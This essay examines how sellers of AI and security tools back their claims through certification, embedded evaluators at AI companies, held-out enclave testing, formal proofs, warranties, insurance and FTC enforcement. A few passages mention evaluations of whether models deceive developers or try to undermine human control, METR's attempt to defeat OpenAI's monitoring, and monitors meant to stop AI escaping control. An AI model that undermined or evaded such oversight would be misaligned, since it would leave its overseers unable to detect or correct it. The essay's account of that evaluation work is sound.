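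Several of Delve's clients, including the AI company Lovable, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. They had lost faith in Delve but still wanted certificates, presumably because their customers kept asking for them. These moves don't suggest lasting distrust of certificates in general, although some distrust may be justified.

A certificate is a credible signal only if bad sellers expect to fail the check. Suppose a certificate would bring a seller $100,000 in extra profit, and a strict check passes 95% of good tools and 10% of bad ones. A good seller would then pay up to $95,000 to take the check and a bad one up to $10,000, so any fee between those amounts keeps only bad sellers away. If the check passed 80% of bad tools, the fee would have to be above $80,000 to keep bad sellers away.

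High fees also shut out small honest sellers. A seller expecting only $20,000 in extra profit would pay at most $19,000 for the strict check. The technology magazine Datamation objected to trust seals for this reason, noting that questionable sites may have the money for them when trustworthy sites do not.

Public money could pay for the tests instead, as it did for the shared tests in speech recognition. Sellers of bad tools would then apply too, because applying would be free, but a strict check would still reject most of them. If 30% of tools on the market were good, 80% of the tools that passed the strict check would be good, compared with 34% of those that passed the weak one. Sellers would then gain by improving their tools rather than by paying a fee.

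### Evaluators inside AI companies

Large AI developers have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff equipment and office space. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so METR's staff can look at this material on the public's behalf. Anthropic can require some redactions, but it cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains.

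METR had already been examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance.

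METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that its research had sped up by a factor of less than two, but it was less certain in a private version. METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

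In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's agreement is more credible because it publishes disagreements like these.

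Readers still cannot check the work behind METR's assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had secured the right to reveal this, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. A committee of British MPs later wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

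An evaluator can also be too close to the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR's published disagreements are evidence against the idea that it simply tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. But an evaluator that can lose its access still has a reason to be careful about what it writes, even if nobody pays it.

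Payment creates a more obvious conflict. Anthropic also chose the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator and will fund its work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture would therefore judge a company that is both its client and its supplier. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are also no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

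OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The terms for Apollo Research and Transluce appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They differ from each other and from those of METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic:

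| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect it | How well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
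| Other limits on publishing | None stated | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | That the company redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions, or a refusal to confirm something, affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

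OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR published its Anthropic assessment one week after finishing it. If a company releases a new model during a delay, the report will describe a product that customers no longer use.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce also wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

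None of this helps much with an ordinary purchase. The evaluators study a developer and its most advanced models, but a customer choosing between two attack filters needs to know how both perform on the same attacks. The closest thing to such a test is METR's work on OpenAI's monitoring systems, which METR has tried to defeat once and plans to assess again. A small vendor could not host a team like this for months, and few evaluators would have time to visit every small vendor.

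### Questions the seller has not seen

Makers can tune a product to a test they know. One analyst suspected that this explained some of the perfect scores in the MITRE evaluations. Testing with data the maker has not seen prevents this, but an evaluator who sends secret questions to a company's AI model usually reveals them to the company. The company will not give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can copy the model.

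MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way around this problem. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini model on questions that Google never saw:

1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that would run the test, and the hardware confirmed that it would run that code.
2. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights went into an enclave, a sealed part of Google's computers.
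3. The model answered the questions inside the enclave.
4. AVERI alone decrypted the results and graded them.

Google therefore could not train the model to answer these questions, and AVERI could not copy the model. In a separate evaluation, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. This also shows how a tester can choose cases that resemble local use.

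AVERI's method prevented Google from tuning Gemini to the test questions, but it gave buyers no evidence they could use, because AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. Publishing the score would not have revealed the questions. If AVERI reused the questions many times, though, Google could gradually learn from the scores which changes helped, and the questions would become less useful as a test.

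### Audits required by law

A seller who volunteers for testing can stop when the results are bad, unless a law requires the tests. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so it is too early to know whether they make buyers more willing to trust AI products. The law covers only large developers, so a company that sells an AI-text detector or an attack filter built on someone else's model would not normally face such an audit.

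Researchers have begun to propose rules for good audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for evaluators to raise concerns. It proposes starting with three areas: how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

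Apollo Research's approach would suit safety tools. An auditor given a claim such as "This filter misses fewer than 1% of attacks of the following kinds" knows what to test and how many cases to use. The AI Evaluator Forum has also published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Readers could then compare how much freedom different evaluators had, even when the evidence is confidential.

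Rules about reporting may not be enough if companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a remedy in pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories there hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they visited reduced their pollution.

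The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show the effect of random assignment alone. It is still good evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them. Random assignment would be harder to organise for AI audits. Many firms can measure smoke from a chimney, but few can assess an advanced AI model, and one of those few, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Random assignment would be more practical for simpler products such as AI-text detectors, because any competent laboratory with texts of known origin could test them.

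Publicly funded tests would also cost less than expected. One public laboratory could run the same 30,000 essays written before ChatGPT through every detector on sale, and hundreds of universities could use the results. The laboratory would have to replace the essays from time to time so that sellers could not train on them.

### Proofs that buyers can check again

A buyer who can repeat a check does not need to trust the person who first did it. For ordinary software, the strongest such check is a machine-checked proof, a chain of logical steps showing that a program has some property. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The buyer can run the checker too, so it does not matter who paid for the proof or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

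In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described formal verification proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to be far too expensive for most sellers. Experts spent 20 person-years on the proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system. If AI makes proofs cheap, small honest sellers will be able to offer them.

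A proof also avoids the limits of the 3/n rule, because it covers every input that its statement describes. A program that accepts 16-byte inputs has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 10²² years to test them all. A tester can therefore only sample them, and an attacker will look for an input outside the sample that makes the program fail.

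But a proof covers only what its statement describes. One of the 123 libraries is for a type of processor called RISC-V. Its proof shows only that test programs built from the library, running one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not show that the programs give the right output. A seller who advertised the library as "proved secure" would be overclaiming, even though the proof is correct.

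Someone therefore has to read the statement and decide whether it matches what the buyer needs, which takes expertise that many buyers lack. The proof may also depend on assumptions about the hardware, or about the software that translates the code into processor instructions. The buyer should also check that the seller supplies the version of the code that the proof covers, because a later update can add a bug.

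For AI safety tools, the hardest part of a proof is writing the statement to be proved. Nobody has a precise logical definition of "harmful request" or "text written by AI", so nobody can prove that a filter or a detector recognises them correctly. A proof could show that every message passes through the filter before it reaches the AI model, and that no message can crash the filter, but the buyer would still need a test to find out how many harmful messages the filter lets through.

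## Warranties, insurance and penalties for false claims

Sellers can also back a claim by promising to pay if the product fails. The buyer then doesn't have to test the product or read a proof, but does have to show that it failed. If sellers won't accept that cost voluntarily, a regulator can impose one by penalising false claims.

### When a promise to pay shows quality

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses hiring to work out when an action reveals quality. Employers in the model cannot observe applicants' productivity before hiring them. Weak applicants produce work worth 1 and strong ones produce work worth 2, and employers pay what they expect an applicant's work to be worth. Education adds nothing to productivity, but each unit costs a weak applicant 1 in money and effort and a strong one 0.5.

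Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weak applicant who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A strong applicant would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only strong applicants study, so employers find that they were right to pay more for education. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. Below 1, weak applicants would study too, and above 2, nobody would.

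Signals can also waste money. A requirement of 1.9 units sorts applicants no better than one of 1.1, but it costs strong applicants more. If half the applicants were strong and nobody studied, employers would pay everyone 1.5, so even the strong applicants who keep 1.25 with the signal would be better off. Spence also showed that a requirement can persist while conveying no information. If employers paid 1.5 to applicants with a certificate and 1 to those without, and the certificate cost everyone 0.2, all applicants would get one. A security certificate that any company can buy would be just as uninformative.

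A warranty can do for a safety tool what education does in Spence's model. Suppose a claim that buyers believe earns the seller $10,000 a year from a customer. A good tool fails with a probability of 1% a year and a bad one with a probability of 20%. Each seller considers a warranty that pays the customer $500,000 after a failure:

| | Good tool | Bad tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost of the full warranty | $5,000 | $100,000 |
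| Seller's result after earning $10,000 | gains $5,000 | loses $90,000 |
| Average yearly cost if exclusions void 95% of payouts | $250 | $5,000 |
| Seller's result after earning $10,000 | gains $9,750 | gains $5,000 |

Only the good seller would offer the full warranty, so buyers can treat it as a sign of quality. With the exclusions, both sellers would offer the warranty, so it would not help buyers tell them apart. The warranty remains a credible signal as long as exclusions void less than 90% of payouts, because the bad seller would still lose money by offering it. If the payout were above $1 million, even the good seller would lose money by offering the warranty.

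Failures that nobody notices reduce what the seller pays out, just as exclusions do. If customers notice only one in 20 of the bad tool's failures, its seller pays $5,000 a year on average, even under a warranty with no exclusions. A warranty against false alarms is likely to be a better signal than one against misses, because customers notice false alarms more readily.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached a different result by considering what buyers should infer when a seller promises less than it could. If a label truthfully promises "at least six apples", a careful buyer will assume that the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers should be just as suspicious of a partial warranty. In Grossman's model, this suspicion leads even sellers of bad products to offer full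 cover. Buyers are then protected, but they can't use warranties to identify the good products.

The result holds only if both sides can see when the product has failed and the customer cannot affect whether it fails. Security tools often do not meet the second condition, because a customer can ignore an alarm or switch off a function, as Target did. Grossman was still surprised that warranties were not more common, remarking that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sells burglar alarms.

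### Warranties sold with security products

Some security companies have offered warranties. Jeremiah Grossman, who founded WhiteHat Security, told Dark Reading (*Cyber Warranties*) that he had come to see the industry as "full of snake oil and lies". In 2014 his company promised to refund the fees of any customer who was hacked and to pay the first $250,000 of the costs. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) lists 13 later warranty announcements, some with limits of $5 million.

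In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore examined 15 warranties sold with security products, mostly by reading the contracts. Ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product, so a customer whose firewall let an attacker in would get at most a new firewall. Of the other five, four paid for some costs of an attack, such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and one paid only ransoms. None covered regulators' fines or claims by third parties.

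The exclusions were often broad. A back-up service excluded breaches through weak or stolen login details. A company that reviewed source code would not pay if attackers used a vulnerability that was unknown at the time. A monitoring service covered only attacks by "APT" groups, skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time. Woods and Moore found this exclusion strange, because ordinary attacks are presumably easier to detect. Most of the warranties also required "proper" maintenance or set a similarly vague condition, which gives the seller room to refuse a claim.

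Some exclusions are reasonable because they reflect what the product cannot do. Woods describes a back-up company whose warranty pays out if a customer has to buy back access to encrypted files, but not if criminals threaten to publish the files, since a back-up cannot keep data secret.

Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties moved too little risk to sellers to fix the market. They still thought the warranties were useful, because the contracts force sellers to state what their products do not do. A seller can claim in a brochure that its product stops all attacks, but if it has to pay for failures, it will list which attacks it means. Woods and Moore did not examine prices, so they could not rule out that sellers of poor products charged more to cover the payouts.

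Woods later looked for evidence that better products carry warranties. He collected 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect laptops and other devices. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others 4.46. The difference is statistically significant because there are so many ratings, but it compares only five products with 26. Ratings also reflect things like service, and customers cannot easily tell how many attacks a product missed. Woods was affiliated with Coalition, a company that sells cyber insurance.

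Coalition argues that these warranties are largely marketing. It cites a 2022 statement by CrowdStrike's chief executive that the company had paid no claims in the four years since it introduced its warranty. However, Coalition sells a competing form of protection, and the absence of payouts could also mean that the product works. If 1,000 customers had held the warranty throughout and the product had failed for 1% of them each year, there would have been about 40 failures. Either failures were much rarer than that, or few of them qualified for a payout, or customers did not notice them. A buyer needs to know which, but cannot tell from the number of payouts alone.

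### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have begun to back similar promises about AI. The oldest product, Munich Re's aiSure, dates from 2018. It works roughly like this:

1. An AI vendor guarantees its customers a level of performance, such as a minimum accuracy.
2. The insurer evaluates the model and agrees to stand behind the guarantee.
3. If the model falls below the agreed level, the vendor owes its customers compensation.
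4. The insurer covers the vendor's loss.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that discriminatory outputs can also trigger payment. Other products insure vendors or users against legal claims over AI errors. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, catalogued 14 products and policy additions that publicly offer AI cover. The following details come from their catalogue and from Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*:

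| Product | Backers | Main subject | Highest reported cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic with aiSure, February 2026 | Mosaic and Munich Re | Losses from defined performance failures | 15 million euros or dollars |
| Armilla, April 2025 | Chaucer and Axis Capital | Liability for AI errors, including hallucinations | $25 million |
| AIUC, July 2025 | Specialist insurance agency | Liability for the actions of AI agents | $50 million |

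Leung and colleagues counted a danger as covered if the seller's public material named it, but they warn that the policy might not pay out under its actual wording. They compared 55 AI-related dangers with 26 products, older types of policy and exclusions. Of the entries where they found a public position, 53% were claims of cover, 27% were unclear and 20% were exclusions. They call the 53% figure an upper bound. Sellers of insurance can therefore overclaim in much the same way as sellers of the tools they insure.

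Insurers are removing AI cover from ordinary business policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed. Its lead author works for AIUC, which gains if companies need separate AI cover, but *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes the same trend and warns of losses that no single policy covers.

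Some insurers of architects and engineers now exclude AI-generated drawings, specifications and code. According to Leung and colleagues, these insurers cite research on how often legal and general-purpose AI tools hallucinate. A vendor of engineering software could therefore lose customers because of errors researchers measured in other companies' legal tools. The insurers' approach resembles the way universities judged AI-text detectors, but it may still be right to be careful when there is little data on engineering tools.

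*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that claims could end up in dispute when a policy does not mention AI. The insurer AXA XL has named four kinds of AI loss, including fraud with faked video or audio and an outage at an AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that AXA XL did not say publicly which policy would pay for each.

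### Why rare, large or disputed harms are hard to insure

An insurer can price a risk if it can estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be, and if customers do not all suffer them at once. Suppose it covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. It should expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, more than 140 claims in a year is extremely unlikely, so $14 million will nearly always cover them.

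Now suppose that all 10,000 companies rely on the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it hits them all. The average yearly loss is still $10 million, but in the bad year the insurer owes $1 billion. It must have access to that much money at all times, which makes the cover far more expensive. The example is extreme, but three companies supply over 80% of the AI models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. For now, they suggest excluding losses caused by faults in those underlying models, including hallucinations.

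That exclusion could make a warranty on a safety tool nearly worthless. Many such tools use another company's model to recognise attacks or false statements, so a missed attack could count as a fault in the underlying model. Disputes would also be common. Trout and colleagues note that without good technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or how a company had set it up.

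Insurers have too little data on rare harms to price them. By the 3/n rule, an insurer would need about 3,000 customer-years without a failure to be confident that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 years of use. The vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Very large harms are even harder to insure, and Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide almost no cover for AI catastrophes that cost more than $50 billion. A company that says its monitor will stop an AI system from escaping human control therefore cannot make the claim credible with an ordinary insurance policy.

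Warranties and insurance are much better suited to frequent, small failures, and Munich Re describes its AI cover as being for failures of this kind. The seller of an AI-text detector could promise to refund a university's fees if the detector flagged more than one in 1,000 essays from an agreed archive written before ChatGPT. Both sides could count the flags, and the seller would know in advance the most it could lose. The promise would not cover AI text the detector missed, but it would back the claim that the detector rarely flags human writing, which matters most to a falsely accused student.

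Insurers also have to tell good tools from bad. In the warranty example, an insurer that couldn't would have to charge every seller the average cost. If 30% of tools were good, that would be $71,500 a year, far more than the $10,000 a seller earns when buyers believe its claim, so no good seller would pay it. AIUC tries to solve this by tying its insurance to a standard, AIUC-1, that requires AI systems to pass tests every quarter. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes another approach. Harbor, a startup that has raised $10 million, plans to monitor its customers' AI agents, block their bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

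If insurers test products well, their prices are evidence of how reliable those products are. A buyer could compare what two vendors pay to insure the same promise. Insurers also have more reason to test strictly than certifiers paid per certificate, because insurers lose money when a product they approved fails. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment, and its mark became a common condition for insurance.

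Insurance can also make sellers careless, since someone else pays for their failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm from advanced AI despite this problem. If a seller has to pay part of each claim, it still has some reason to improve its product, and its warranty remains a better signal of quality.

### What evidence the law requires

American sellers must have evidence for an objective claim before they advertise it. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) explains that the company's evidence must be "competent and reliable" and sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. The company must also keep the evidence. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the standard for AI products is still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

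For a detector, quantity could mean enough texts to support the claimed error rate, quality could mean texts like those customers submit, and timeliness could mean tests on the latest AI models.

The evidence rule applies whether or not the seller lied, so it is useful in a market where, as Grigg argues, sellers may not know how well their own products work. A warranty has the same advantage, because the seller pays even for failures it did not expect.

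In September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of AI cases. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. Evolv and Workado also settled with the FTC, and neither settlement required proof that anyone had intended to deceive. Pieces Technologies settled with Texas under state law.

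Not every AI case concerns an overclaim. The FTC's order against Sitejabber, which used AI in its review platform, was about misrepresented customer ratings. Its case against the AI writing service Rytr was about a tool that could produce fake reviews. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, saying it placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Because the Rytr case was not about accuracy claims, the reversal did not weaken the rule that sellers need evidence for such claims.

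Securities law protects investors from similar claims. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission over false statements about their use of AI. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that publicly offers to cover this kind of misrepresentation, because insurers generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing. This exclusion helps deterrence, since a company that could insure itself against penalties for lying would have less reason to stop.

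### Whether penalties deter and whom they help

A penalty deters overclaiming only if it costs sellers more, on average, than they gain by overclaiming. Suppose a seller gains $10,000 a year from each of 100 customers by overclaiming, or $2 million in two years. If regulators catch one such seller in ten after two years, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make overclaiming unprofitable. Lumosity paid $2 million and Workado paid nothing, although Crowell & Moring notes that each later violation of the order against Workado could cost it up to $53,088.

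The calculation leaves out legal fees, customers' lawsuits and lost sales, which may hurt a company more than the penalty. The FTC's settlement with Evolv also let some schools cancel their contracts, which could cost the company far more than a small fine. Still, a seller that expects to be bought or to run out of money within two years has little reason to fear an order that is three years away.

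Honest sellers gain if penalties make false claims less common. If enforcement persuaded half of the bad sellers in the earlier example to stop claiming 99% accuracy, the chance that a tool advertised with that claim was good would rise from 30% to 46%. But honest sellers have to pay for evidence, which will be hard for small companies unless regulators accept results from a shared public test.

Penalties could also add to distrust of an entire type of product. When the FTC announced the Workado case, it compared the company's detector to a coin toss. A university administrator who saw only that remark might well conclude that AI-text detectors do not work, shortly before the first strong results for newer detectors appeared. Nobody seems to have measured whether the announcement had this effect, and it may have reached few people, since the FTC received only two public comments before it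 made the order final.

A regulator can limit the damage by naming the version and kind of text it tested, reporting both error rates, and saying that the result applies only to that product. The order's publication rule may do more for honest sellers than a fine would, because it lets buyers compare a claim with the evidence for it. But the rule binds only Workado. A competitor the FTC has never investigated must have evidence for its accuracy claims, but does not have to show it to customers.
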